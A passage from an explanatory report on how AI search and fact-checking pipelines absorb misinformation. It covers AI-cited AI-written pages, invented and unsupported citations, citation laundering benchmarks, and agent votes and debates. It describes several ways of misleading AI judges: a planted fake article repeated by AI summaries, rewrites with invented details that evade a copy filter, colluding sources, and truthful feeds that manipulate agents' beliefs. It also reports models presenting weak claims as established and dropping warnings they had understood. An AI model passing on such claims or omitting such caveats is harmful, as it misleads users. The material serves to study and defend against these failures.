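AI systems now write many of the pages that other AI systems cite, which raises the possibility of a loop. To prove one, someone would have to trace a claim from one system's output to a published page, then into another system's answer, and then back to the web as new support for the claim. The documented cases cover only parts of this route.

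In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) measured how often AI search tools cite AI-written text. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions on politics, health and the environment. The answers cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could read 19,154 of them. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, classified about 16% of the readable pages as AI-written. The share ranged from about 7% for ChatGPT to about 28% for Copilot.

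The detector made no errors on 200 human-written texts, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI text. If AI did write all of those articles, 16% is an underestimate. But AI-written text isn't necessarily false, and the audit didn't check the pages' accuracy or trace where their claims came from. Some of the flagged pages were in the US government's archive of medical papers, and 28 were from Factually, a site that describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool". One AI system's research had therefore become a source for another, which is a step towards a loop but not a complete one.

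More is known about the origins of Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. According to PolitiFact, Musk said on a podcast that his team had told Grok to go through the top million Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete". Other companies' assistants soon began to cite Grokipedia. Gizmodo's *LLM Brainrot Is Here* reports that the Guardian asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 more than a dozen questions and the model cited Grokipedia nine times, on subjects such as Iran's political structures and the historian Richard Evans. Gizmodo got similar results with its own questions. The citations appeared on obscure subjects rather than those where Grokipedia was already known for misleading claims. OpenAI told the Guardian that its model draws on a broad range of public sources and viewpoints.

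Grokipedia remains a minor source overall. It appeared in about 263,000 ChatGPT answers to 13.6 million prompts, or roughly 2%, according to figures from Ahrefs, a company that sells search data, reported by the marketing news site Storyboard18. Wikipedia had about 2.9 million citations in the same set. In March 2026, *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (Law, 2026) put the totals across several AI products at 356,200 for Grokipedia and 24.9 million for Wikipedia.

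An answer that cites both encyclopedias for the same fact may be using one source twice. Law compared 10,000 pairs of articles on the same subjects and found an average semantic similarity of 0.79, versus about 0.62 for mismatched pairs. Two independent articles on one subject would also resemble each other, so Musk's description of the method is better evidence that one encyclopedia depends on the other.

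Grokipedia's departures from Wikipedia may be poorly supported. In the articles PolitiFact reviewed, the new material lacked references, had references that didn't support it, or was misleading or opinionated. Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Is Eating Itself & The SEO Industry Is The Source* reports that Grokipedia's entry on the singer Feist said her father had died in May 2021 and cited an article from 2017. *What did Elon change?* (2025), a comparison of the two encyclopedias, found that Grokipedia cites the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while English Wikipedia cites neither. The paper calls these numbers trivial as a share of all Grokipedia's sources.

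A checker gains little when Grokipedia agrees with Wikipedia, and has reason to be suspicious when it doesn't. The Guardian and Gizmodo showed that ChatGPT cites Grokipedia, but not that it treats the two encyclopedias as separate confirmations of a false claim.

*The AI Slop Loop*, by the search consultant Lily Ray, describes a closer case. In 2025 Ray asked Perplexity for the latest news about her trade, and it reported a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update", a supposed change to how Google ranks pages. No such update had happened. Perplexity cited two posts on marketing agencies' blogs, both of which Ray judged to be AI-written. Months later, she found chatbots still describing the update as real.

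Ray's "working theory" is that the fabricated update originated in one AI-written article and other sites' automated systems copied it. She didn't trace which site came first. Two blogs are very unlikely to have independently invented an update with the same name and month, but they might have got the same false answer from the same model without either copying the other. Either way, Perplexity's two citations provided no more evidence than one would have.

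In a later test, Ray knew where the false story originated because she had published it herself. In January 2026 she posted an AI-generated article about another fake update, which Google had supposedly approved "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, repeated the story, including the detail about the pizza. ChatGPT repeated it too, but added that it didn't match Google's official announcements. Ray deleted the article after automated feeds and copying sites had begun to spread it.

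Her article was the only source, so the summaries repeated its claim without even a false confirmation from a second one. Similarly, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% of lies after one report. The test shows a claim passing from an AI-written page to an AI answer, but nobody recorded whether any site then used that answer as a source, so the full loop is likely but unproven. Such a loop could form without a new model. According to Search Engine Journal, a search tool can pick up a false page as soon as it is indexed, whereas false text in training data has no effect until the next round of training.

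### Removing the copies

If a judge can't be trusted to discount copies, a pipeline can remove them before the judge sees the evidence. Metales and colleagues tested this for a model that keeps learning from the news, with a judge approving each claim before the model trains on it. A fact-checking pipeline could put the same filter between its search agent and its judge. In its full form, it works like this:

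1. Put the reports of a claim in order of time.
2. Compare each report with the earlier ones by five-word sequences. If the overlap with one of them is at least 0.6, add the report to that one's group.
3. Compare the names, dates, numbers and quotations as well. If fewer than 40% of those in the later report are new, add it to the earlier report's group.
4. If neither comparison finds a match, start a new group.
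5. Show the judge the earliest report from each group, up to ten in all, and ask for a new judgement whenever this selection changes.

The comparison of names and numbers is there to catch rewrites:

novelty = items found only in the later report / all items in the later report

If a rewrite contains 20 such items and 4 are new, its novelty is 0.2 and it joins the group. In tests, the typical phi4 rewrite scored 0.21, compared with 0.68 for the typical independent report of the same event.

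The researchers first simulated a stream of claims, using only the measured accuracy of the word comparison. Showing the four judges one report per group reduced the share of copied lies they accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, and the share of true claims they accepted by at most 4.2 points. The researchers then inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles and ran both comparisons on the text, with phi4 and Llama 3.2 as judges. The table shows the share of claims accepted in the second experiment.

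| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per group | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |
| Lies in reprints | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| Lies in AI rewrites | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| Lies in AI rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| Lies from two colluding sources | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |

The result for reprints is inflated because the same word comparison had earlier found the groups of reprints used in the test. It caught 92% of the reprints that the researchers edited themselves. The results for rewrites don't have this problem. The word comparison alone missed all 10,260 rewritten copies, so the whole gain there came from comparing names and numbers. An attacker can undo part of that gain by adding invented witnesses and figures.

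With the filter, Llama's acceptance rate for true claims fell by 10 points, because repetition had been leading it to accept those as well. This loss can leave a judge worse off when sources collude, agreeing on a lie without copying each other, because the filter has no copies to remove. Llama kept accepting the same lies while accepting fewer truths, so the share of lies among the claims it accepted rose from 23% to 30%.

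One missed copy can be enough to mislead a judge, since it looks like a second source. If the filter catches each of ten copies 92% of the time and its misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.92^10 = 57%

An attacker therefore gains by sending more copies, but less than if each copy were missed independently. When phi4 rewrote each of 20 articles ten times, the comparison of names and numbers let at least one copy through for 15% of the articles. Independent misses would have given 46%, but the misses tended to fall on the same articles.

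Counting groups can't replace the judge. A rule that accepted any claim with two separate groups behind it let through 99% of the colluding lies. It also rejected about half of the true claims, because those claims had only one original source in this experiment.

Comparing names and numbers works worst on ordinary journalism. Metales and colleagues collected 63 pairs of articles that reporters had written in different words from the same agency story, press release or other source. The comparison recognised only 17% of the pairs, because reporters usually add names and figures of their own. The AI rewrites were easier to catch because the models were told to keep every name and number. A retelling of the Connery letter with an added paragraph about his films could easily pass as a second source.

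Metales and colleagues suggest comparing agency credits, outlet ownership, publication times and shared errors as well as the wording. For the Connery letter, the line "Source: Scoopertino" at the end of JoBlo's article would be enough to group the two stories, provided the search agent had kept the end of the article.

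## Citation laundering: a weak source reported as established fact

A citation in a fact-check can go wrong in three ways. It can be invented, like the "2008 biography" of Steve Jobs that a model cited in favour of the Connery letter. It can be unsupported, leading to a real page that doesn't back up the sentence, such as a history of Apple's advertising that never mentions Connery. Or it can have a weak origin, leading to a page that makes the claim but got it from an unreliable source, as JoBlo got the letter from Scoopertino.

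A checker can expose most invented references by looking up the title or opening the link. To catch an unsupported citation, the checker has to read the page and compare it with the claim. A page that repeats a weak source passes both checks, so the checker also has to find out where the page got its information. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) points out that studies of source quality usually give a page one fixed rating, although the page may suit one question and not another. For instance, Scoopertino is a bad source on Connery's career but the best one on where the letter came from.

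### Invented references

CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a February 2025 test of eight AI search tools by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. The testers gave each tool excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. An ordinary Google search would find each article within its first three results. The AI tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity got 37% wrong and Grok 3 got 94% wrong. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers. In Grok 3's 200 tests, 154 citations led to error pages.

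Invented links now seem to be rare in everyday use. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, analysed 171,264 conversations that 613 people donated from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and found that 1 to 2% of the cited links were invented. Part of the difference comes from the task. The Tow Center asked for one particular article, so a tool that couldn't find it had to decline or guess. In ordinary conversations, the chatbots mostly cited pages that their own searches had just returned.

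Invented references remain a problem in documents written with AI help. *MuninAI* (2026) cites an audit that estimated about 146,000 in preprints and journal articles from 2025 alone. Some papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, also contained them. The organisers said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that incorrect references in 1.1% of papers would not necessarily invalidate the papers' content. An author might have given a model a partial description of a real source and asked it to format the reference. This defence is reasonable for a paper whose experiments support its findings without the references, but weak for a fact-check, where the sources are the evidence.

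### The KPMG report

The accounting and consulting firm KPMG's October 2025 report, *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, contained invented details and unsupported citations. It included case studies of companies that supposedly used AI agents. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI writing and checking citations, published the original analysis of the report's references, *Chasing the Hallucinations*. Only 5 of the 45 references were accurate. Another 28 had a wrong title, author or date but seemed to refer to a real source, and 12 were too vague to trace.

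GPTZero also judged whether the 33 traceable sources supported the case studies that cited them. Combining its two lists gives these counts:

| GPTZero's rating of the reference | Source supports the claim | Supports it partly | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Altered, rated "unsure" (12) | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Altered, rated "hallucination" (16) | 6 | 4 | 6 |

An accurate reference did not guarantee that the source supported the claim. Only one of the five accurate references fully supported its case study, compared with six of the 16 that GPTZero called hallucinations. The sample is small, and GPTZero had to guess which source a garbled reference meant, but the results show why a pipeline must check whether a source supports the claim as well as whether it exists.

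Some of the unsupported claims had little to do with their sources. The report described the Austrian electricity company Verbund as using AI agents in an energy service for households. The closest match for the reference was a press release about Verbund's investment in a Swedish start-up, Qurrent, and it mentioned neither AI agents nor smart appliances. For its claims about AI agents at the railway company JR East, the report seems to have cited a 2019 press release that didn't mention AI.

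GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, but the Financial Times verified the errors, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients*. UBS, the UK's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London all disputed what KPMG's report said about them.

By then, trade publications and a major Czech newspaper had covered the report, and GPTZero found ChatGPT and Gemini citing it. Some of the coverage repeated a claim, credited in the report to "KPMG research", that 55% of chief executives ranked AI as their top investment priority. In KPMG's own survey of chief executives from the same month, the figure for a similar statement was 71%. An agent that cites one of these news stories has a real page that supports its sentence, even though the story relies on a report with bad references. GPTZero's chief executive,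 Edward Tian, calls the results "secondary hallucinations". The report is no longer online, according to the accounting news site Going Concern, but taking it down doesn't correct the stories that repeated it.

### Real pages that don't support the claim

Unsupported citations are much more common than invented ones in AI research reports. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations, then checked the links automatically. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right subject, but the cited pages supported only 39 to 77% of the claims. Someone who clicks a few links and sees relevant pages could easily trust claims that those pages don't support.

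More research made the citations worse. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two of the models could make. The table shows the share of claims that the cited pages supported.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Onweller and colleagues blame information overload, since a model that has read many pages may mix up their contents. Their scoring could have added to the drop. It applies a link to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, so a long passage with one link at the end can count as several failures. It also counts a claim as unsupported when the judging model is uncertain. Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages, however, so checking only whether links worked or were relevant would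 have missed the decline. Pipelines like DEFAME, which search again when the evidence seems thin, need to check their citations after the last round of searching as well as the first.

Other audits give very different rates. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on AI search, cites one in which about 11% of 98,020 claims lacked sufficient support. *Verified Misguidance* cites an older one in which only 51.5% of cited statements were fully supported. The audits tested different systems and used different standards for support, so comparing them doesn't show whether citations are improving.

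Sometimes the search finds evidence for a claim, but the answer cites a different page. In Amani and colleagues' study, 14 to 53% of the claims from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were supported only by pages that the search returned but the answer didn't cite. At least 15 to 20% of claims had no support in any page the search found, and these claims received the lowest scores for accuracy.

### Which agent loses the support

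When several agents work on a report, any of them may have caused a bad citation. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through three open-source research systems that divide the work much as fact-checking pipelines do. Searcher agents condense web pages, researcher agents write notes with citations, and an orchestrator turns the notes into a report.

A judging model searched the material each agent had received for passages that supported each sentence the agent wrote. If there were none, the agent had made something up. Otherwise, the model checked whether the passages had citations and whether the agent had kept those citations. The table shows the results for AI-Q, a system from the chip maker Nvidia.

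| Agent | Sentences or extracts with a mistake | Share of errors in the final report |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher, extracts from one page | 3.8% | none |
| Searcher, summaries of several pages | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |

The researcher made mistakes more than twice as often as the orchestrator, yet the orchestrator received most of the blame for the final report. This was partly because many of the researcher's sentences never reached the report. It was also because Hirsch and colleagues traced errors backwards from the orchestrator and stopped at the first agent that had made a mistake. If the researcher invented a figure and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, only the orchestrator was blamed.

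Most of the orchestrator's errors involved missing or incomplete citations, and about 30% were invented content. In some cases, a searcher made up a claim, and the researcher and the orchestrator both repeated it. An agent that checks only whether its output matches its input would miss this kind of error.

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two simple fixes on 50 questions. Giving the orchestrator extracts from the cited pages instead of the researcher's notes raised the share of claims with supporting citations from 64.5% to 69.7%. Telling the orchestrator not to use information without citations raised it to 69.6%. Each figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the true gains could be small. The gain from using extracts fits with AIC CTU's approach of giving its verdict model the original text.

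### Two meanings of citation laundering

A cited page may support only a weaker version of the claim. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) uses "citation laundering" for cases where a related source makes an exaggerated claim look justified. In one example, an answer claims that a person with Ebola typically infects 2.0 others, but the passage it cites gives a range of 1.5 to 2.0. In another, the source says men *may* have been more susceptible to a historical plague, and the answer leaves out "may".

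*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) uses the same term for a claim that several pages seem to confirm although they all depend on one weak source. A checker can catch Wang and colleagues' kind of laundering by reading the cited page closely, but it can't detect this kind from any single page that repeats the claim, because the problem lies in where the pages got it.

Wang and colleagues' benchmark, ForceBench, tests whether a judging model notices exaggeration. It has 198 cited passages, each with two claims. One claim matches what the passage says, and the other is slightly stronger. The judge scores both claims, and fails if the stronger one does at least as well:

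failure rate = pairs in which the stronger claim scores as high or higher / all pairs

Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, failed on 47.2% of pairs when they were told only to check whether the passage supported the claim. The rate fell to 24.5% when they were told to check whether the passage justified a claim of that strength. It was 50.9% when the instructions contained irrelevant criteria, so the improvement didn't come just from more detailed instructions. The models were best at noticing when a link between two things had been changed into a cause, and worse at noticing changes to numbers, dates and expressions of doubt.

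A judge fails whether it calls both Ebola claims "partially supported" or rejects both, so these rates don't mean that the judges accepted nearly half of the exaggerations. Wang and colleagues also chose passages that were easy to exaggerate, so the benchmark doesn't measure how common exaggeration is. It does show that changing one instruction can improve a pipeline's judgements.

### Echoes of a weak source

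One LaunderBench test question is about the melting point of Karneth bronze, an alloy that doesn't exist. Four pages that look like reference works and trade sites list it as 924 °C and present the figure as well established. All four cite the same blog, whose author melts scrap metal in a garage and writes that "my gut says it might be around 924 °C". GPT-4o-mini received all five pages and was told to say how well established the answer was. It replied that the figure was "widely documented across multiple sources".

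Jiao and colleagues built 100 cases like this on 20 kinds of subject. Claude Opus wrote the pages, and a program arranged the links between them. In some cases each page cites the next in a line, and in others all the pages cite the origin directly. The cases that are hardest to detect by eye have two chains that look separate but lead back to the same origin. The subjects are invented, which prevents a model from answering from memory. GPT-5.5 checked that it had no prior knowledge of the subject and that the origin was weak. These and other checks rejected about 40% of the first drafts.

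Ninety-six cases also have a matched control, in which independent primary records support the same claim. For Karneth bronze, those records include a laboratory report and an entry in an alloy registry. The controls are needed because a model that treated every claim as doubtful would get a perfect score on the weak cases.

Seven of the twelve models presented between 29% and 96% of the weak claims as established. The other five did so for at most 5% and accepted 79% to 100% of the controls. When the six worst-performing models accepted a weak claim, 79% of their answers appealed to agreement between sources, which is the same mistake as counting copies.

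When one of the pages carried an editor's note saying that the figure was unverified and came from one unsupported source, none of the twelve models accepted more than 4% of the claims, including the models that had accepted many weak claims without the note. The note that had little effect on Llama 3.2 and phi4 in the experiment with reprinted lies was weaker, since it didn't describe the shared source as unreliable.

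In the main test, a model could succeed by noticing that the blogger admitted to guessing, without following any links. Jiao and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which all the pages used the same neutral style. Each of its 100 pairs contained two versions of the same five pages, with only two links changed. In one version everything went back to a single registry entry, and in the other everything went back to two independent entries. The table shows how often each model called the claim established in each test.

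| Model | Main test: weak origin | Main test: controls | Links only: one origin | Links only: two origins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 70% | 100% | 72% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Qwen3 30B | 53% | 97% | 76% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
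| o3 | 5% | 100% | 12% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 100% | 68% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% | 4% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 79% | 53% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 92% | 0% | 50% |

Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus responded decisively to the links. Haiku and Sonnet, which had done almost perfectly in the main test, accepted most of the claims that had a single origin. Their earlier caution came from the wording of the weak page, so they might miss a weak source whose wording seems reliable, such as satire written like ordinary news.

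Accepting a claim from one registry entry isn't necessarily a mistake, because an official register may be enough to establish when a town was founded. A model that accepts both the one-source and two-source versions of a claim may have a lower standard of proof than Jiao and colleagues. In the test, a second independent source made little or no difference to most of the models. Opus was stricter and rejected half of the claims even when they had two independent sources.

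### Keeping the warning in a handoff

A model that recognises a weak source can still fail to warn the next agent about it. Jiao and colleagues followed this through a handoff between two calls to the same model:

1. GPT-4o reads the five pages and fills in a form about the sources. It can label them as independent, as one unverified origin, as circular, or as unknown. It correctly identified 97 of the 100 weak cases.
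2. GPT-4o also writes a short summary for a colleague who will answer the user's question.
3. A second call to GPT-4o receives the summary but not the pages or the form, and writes the answer. It called 76 of the 100 claims established.
4. In another version, the second call receives both the summary and the label from the form. It called only 3 claims established, the same 3 that the first call had labelled wrongly.

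GPT-4o judged nearly every case correctly, but its summaries usually didn't convey that judgement. A summary might report that several sources agree on 924 °C and leave out the garage, so the second call receives nothing that casts doubt on the figure. The table shows how four models performed with their own labels and with a label from Claude Opus, which had identified all 100 weak cases.

| Answering model | Weak cases it labelled correctly | Called established: own summary | Own summary and label | Summary and label from Opus |
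|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 96 | 73 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 78 | 8 | 0 |

With the labels from Opus, the four models made no errors on 400 weak claims and accepted all 384 controls. The results were identical when a program turned the same label into a fixed English sentence. But when Opus wrote the warning in its own words, the models accepted only 344 of the 384 controls, because Opus sometimes added other reservations to its summaries.

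The answering models followed wrong labels almost as consistently as correct ones. In another run, GPT-4.1-mini supplied the labels and wrongly described 41 of the 100 weak cases as having independent sources. The four answering models called the claim established in 159 of the 164 answers with a wrong label and in none of the 236 with a correct one. A wrong label can mislead every agent that receives it, like an error that spreads when agents discuss a claim. The danger is greatest in a pipeline that stores its findings for later claims, as MERMAID does.

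The choice of labelling model therefore matters most, and the model needs testing on good sources as well as bad ones. Mistral 7B, a small open model, labelled all 100 weak cases correctly but recognised only 1 of the 96 controls. It would cast doubt on nearly every well-supported claim in a pipeline. Nine models labelled every case in both groups correctly. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had accepted 29% of the weak claims when it only answered the question. Asking a model directly about its sources seems to bring out knowledge that it doesn't otherwise use.

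A cheap model can label well. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini labelled 1,000 cases for about $1.40, and the four answering models again made no errors with its labels. GPT-5 mini also accepted none of the weak claims when it answered the questions itself, so a separate label may not be worth adding for a single question. Labels are more useful when several agents need the same evidence, or when a person wants to inspect the judgement before a verdict goes out.

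### From test cases to the real web

LaunderBench's percentages depend heavily on how the cases are written. When o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote new sets of cases, the five commercial models that had done worst accepted an average of 31% of the weak claims in o3's set and 39% in Gemini's, down from 67% in the original. The other five commercial models accepted none of the weak claims in either new set. The answers date from June and July 2026, and newer models have since surpassed most of those tested. The finding that a summary can leave out a warning its writer had understood will probably last longer than the percentages.

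The researchers gave every fictional page a placeholder web address to avoid using real sites. In 13 of the 96 controls, Claude Sonnet rejected good evidence partly because the addresses looked fake, which accounts for much of its low score. Each handoff carried only one claim. A long fact-check needs a label for each part of the claim, and no one has tested whether the models would keep each label with the right part.

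A smaller test used 20 real cases of circular reporting, including false stories about who invented the toaster and about the "Brazilian aardvark", a made-up name for the coati. Given pages that repeated the claims, GPT-4o-mini classified 12 of the 20 as established, and Claude Opus classified 1. When the researchers added a page that exposed the error, GPT-4o-mini's count fell to 1 and Opus's to 0. Opus had an unfair advantage because it had memorized some of the hoaxes in training.

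For ten of these cases, Jiao and colleagues also found the unsourced Wikipedia edit where the claim first appeared. GPT-4o-mini accepted 7 of the 10 claims whether or not it was shown the original edit, apparently treating the edit as one more source that agreed. In six cases, the Wikipedia article later cited pages that repeated its own claim, so people had completed the kind of loop that remains unproven for AI-written pages. One of the original edits carried a "citation needed" warning, but the pages that copied the edit left the warning out.

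Twenty cases are too few to show how often this happens on the web, but agents probably encounter weak sources regularly. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite research showing that reputable news sites block AI crawlers more often than sites containing misinformation do. An agent may therefore have to use a weaker source because it can't open a better one.

LaunderBench also gives the models information that a working pipeline would have to find. Its main test always includes the weak original source and states which page cites which. If a pipeline's search agent misses the original page, the labelling model can't report a caveat that appears only there. In a 30-case pilot where only the original page carried a caveat, GPT-4o-mini accepted 2 weak claims when shown that page and 23 when shown only the confident retellings. Claude Haiku's count rose from 0 to 5.

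Many web pages don't say where they got a claim, and clues such as publication dates and similar wording may be missing or misleading. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, propose recording such cases as unresolved instead of assuming the sources are independent. They showed that software can apply this rule consistently to made-up records, but not that it can find hidden relationships between real pages.

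## Votes and debates between agents, and agreement on false evidence

Many pipelines ask several agents for a verdict, in the hope that some will catch mistakes the others make. The adjudicator then counts their votes or weighs their arguments. Both methods depend on the agents making different mistakes, because agents that make the same mistake reach a false consensus.

### How a group reaches a verdict

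In a panel vote, each agent reads the evidence and gives a label, and the most common label wins. A designer can also set a threshold other than half, as RealTiCheck does for pieces of evidence. The agents don't need to communicate, so they can work at the same time.

Ning, Lin and colleagues (2025) designed MAD-Fact to check long answers written by language models through debate between agents. A "clerk" agent splits the answer into single factual claims. A jury of agents, each playing a different professional role, searches for evidence on every claim, debates it and labels it true or false. A judge agent then combines the jurors' assessments into a final label. Ning and colleagues report that MAD-Fact consistently outperformed SAFE and FIRE, which rely on a single model to judge each claim. However, a jury makes more model calls than a single judge, so the comparison doesn't show whether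 the debate or the extra computing was responsible.

In DebateCV, two agents argue fixed, opposite positions on a claim over several rounds, and a moderator weighs their arguments and gives the verdict. One debater always looks for objections, even when the claim seems obviously true. But one debater is also usually arguing for a wrong answer, so the moderator has to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one.

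Lo, Shalin and colleagues, in *Claim Verification with Adversarial Reasoning and Planning*, use teams instead of single debaters. Their system, CARP, works like this:

1. One agent splits the claim, another plans the order in which to check the parts, and a search gathers evidence for both teams.
2. A support team looks for evidence and reasoning in favour of the claim, while a refutation team looks for the opposite. Each team can include agents that run on different language models. Their instructions tell them to admit it when they can't find enough evidence for their side.
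3. Each team reads the other's statements and looks for errors. An agent may change its position, but it has to explain why and give a new confidence score.
4. A neutral moderator reads the whole record and decides.

CARP has only two verdicts and treats a claim without conclusive support as refuted, so it can't abstain.

### What the extra agents add

Lo and colleagues tested CARP on HOVER and FEVEROUS-S. The table gives macro-F1 scores when the systems had to search for their own evidence. PACAR is an earlier system that also divides the work among agents.

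| System | HOVER, two articles | HOVER, three | HOVER, four | FEVEROUS-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACAR with GPT-3.5 | 73.1 | 64.1 | 63.8 | 72.6 |
| CARP with GPT-4o | 74.0 | 65.6 | 64.1 | 72.6 |
| CARP with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 74.9 | 66.5 | 65.4 | 73.2 |
| CARP with Llama 8B and Qwen 7B | 74.6 | 65.5 | 62.8 | 71.3 |
| The same, without opposing teams | 72.4 | 64.0 | 60.2 | 68.2 |

Removing the opposing teams lowered CARP's score by 1.5 to 3.2 points. This also removed many of the model calls, so the loss may come partly from using less computation on each claim. Lo and colleagues ran each setup only once, which makes small differences hard to interpret. Removing the step that rewrites vague sub-claims, such as "Bonnie Hunt costarred in the same movie", lowered scores more, by 2.7 to 5.2 points, so much of CARP's performance has little to do with debate.

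For a HOVER claim that needs three articles, CARP with GPT-4o makes about 29 calls and uses about 180,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Adding Claude as a second model raised macro-F1 by 0.9 points but increased these totals to about 46 calls and 210,000 tokens. The paper doesn't compare CARP with a single model that uses the same amount of computing, so GPT-4o might have gained as much by using the extra calls for its own second attempts.

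A second model can also make the results worse. When CARP had no evidence and relied on memory, adding Claude lowered GPT-4o's score from 71.7 to 68.9 on two-article claims and from 59.0 to 55.0 on four-article claims. The models had no documents to resolve their disagreements, and the moderator then seems to have favoured "refuted".

### The arithmetic of five votes

Suppose five judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

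three right: 10 × 0.8^3 × 0.2^2 = 0.205

four right: 5 × 0.8^4 × 0.2 = 0.410

all five right: 0.8^5 = 0.328

total: 0.942

If five judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right with probability 10(0.8³)(0.2²) + 5(0.8⁴)(0.2) + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94, where the 10 and the 5 count the ways to choose which judges are right. Voting therefore cuts the error rate from 20% to about 6%. But if the judges always err together, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and four of the five calls add no accuracy.

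Most real panels probably lie in between. Suppose the evidence misleads all five judges on one claim in ten, and on the other claims each judge is independently right eight times out of nine. Each judge is still right 80% of the time overall (0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8), and the majority is right 89% of the time. A larger panel of such judges couldn't exceed 90%, because they would all be wrong on the claims with misleading evidence.

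Shared errors also change what a split vote means. The table shows how often the majority would be wrong for each possible vote.

| Vote | Independent errors | Evidence misleads everyone on one claim in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0.1% | 17% |
| 4–1 | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| 3–2 | 20% | 11% |

If agents make errors independently, a unanimous verdict is almost certainly right and a close one is more doubtful. If their errors come from shared false evidence, unanimous verdicts are the least reliable, because they include every claim on which all the agents accepted that evidence.

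Agents can share an error because they run on the same model, read the same evidence, or see one another's answers. Using two different models only partly solves the first problem. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. For comparison, two judges picking at random from AVeriTeC's three wrong labels would agree a third of the time.

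### Judges who read the same feed

Experiments published in 2026 measured how the other two causes affect groups of agents. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, studied shared evidence by giving agents feeds of truthful posts that hinted at a rumour without establishing it. They used 1,090 rumours from six news events on Twitter. One rumour was that the police officer Ahmed Merabet was the first victim of the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo. The feed reported that he was present when the attack began, and later that he had died, but neither fact shows that he was the first victim.

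Hu and colleagues had five copies of the same model each read a feed separately and write a report before being told which rumour was under test. The copies then judged the rumour. The researchers combined the copies' answers both by majority vote and by giving the feed and all five reports to a judge agent.

| Who decided | Rumours accepted |
|---|---|
| One agent | more than 65% for 12 of 14 models |
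| Majority of five agents | 59.6–75.0%, depending on the group of models |
| Judge with the feed and five reports | 57.7–69.5%, depending on the group of models |

In the published example about Merabet, all five agents and the judge accepted the rumour. The judge sometimes overruled the agents, as it did when four of five accepted that the gunman in a shooting in Ottawa was a convert to Islam. But even though the judge had the original posts and every agent's reasoning, its acceptance rate was still at least half in every group of models. The agents' reports were often confident, which may have persuaded the judge that someone had already established the missing link.

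Voting was unlikely to help here because most of the individual judges were wrong. If five judges each accept a rumour 70% of the time and err independently, their majority accepts it 84% of the time. The measured rates were lower than 84% and close to those of single agents, as one would expect if nearly every copy of a model accepted the same rumours.

An agent failed if it accepted a rumour that the posts didn't establish. Such a rumour can turn out to be true, so these percentages don't exactly measure belief in falsehoods. Accepting it is still a serious failure for a fact-checker, because the rumour is then presented as supported by the evidence when it isn't.

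### Judges who see one another's answers

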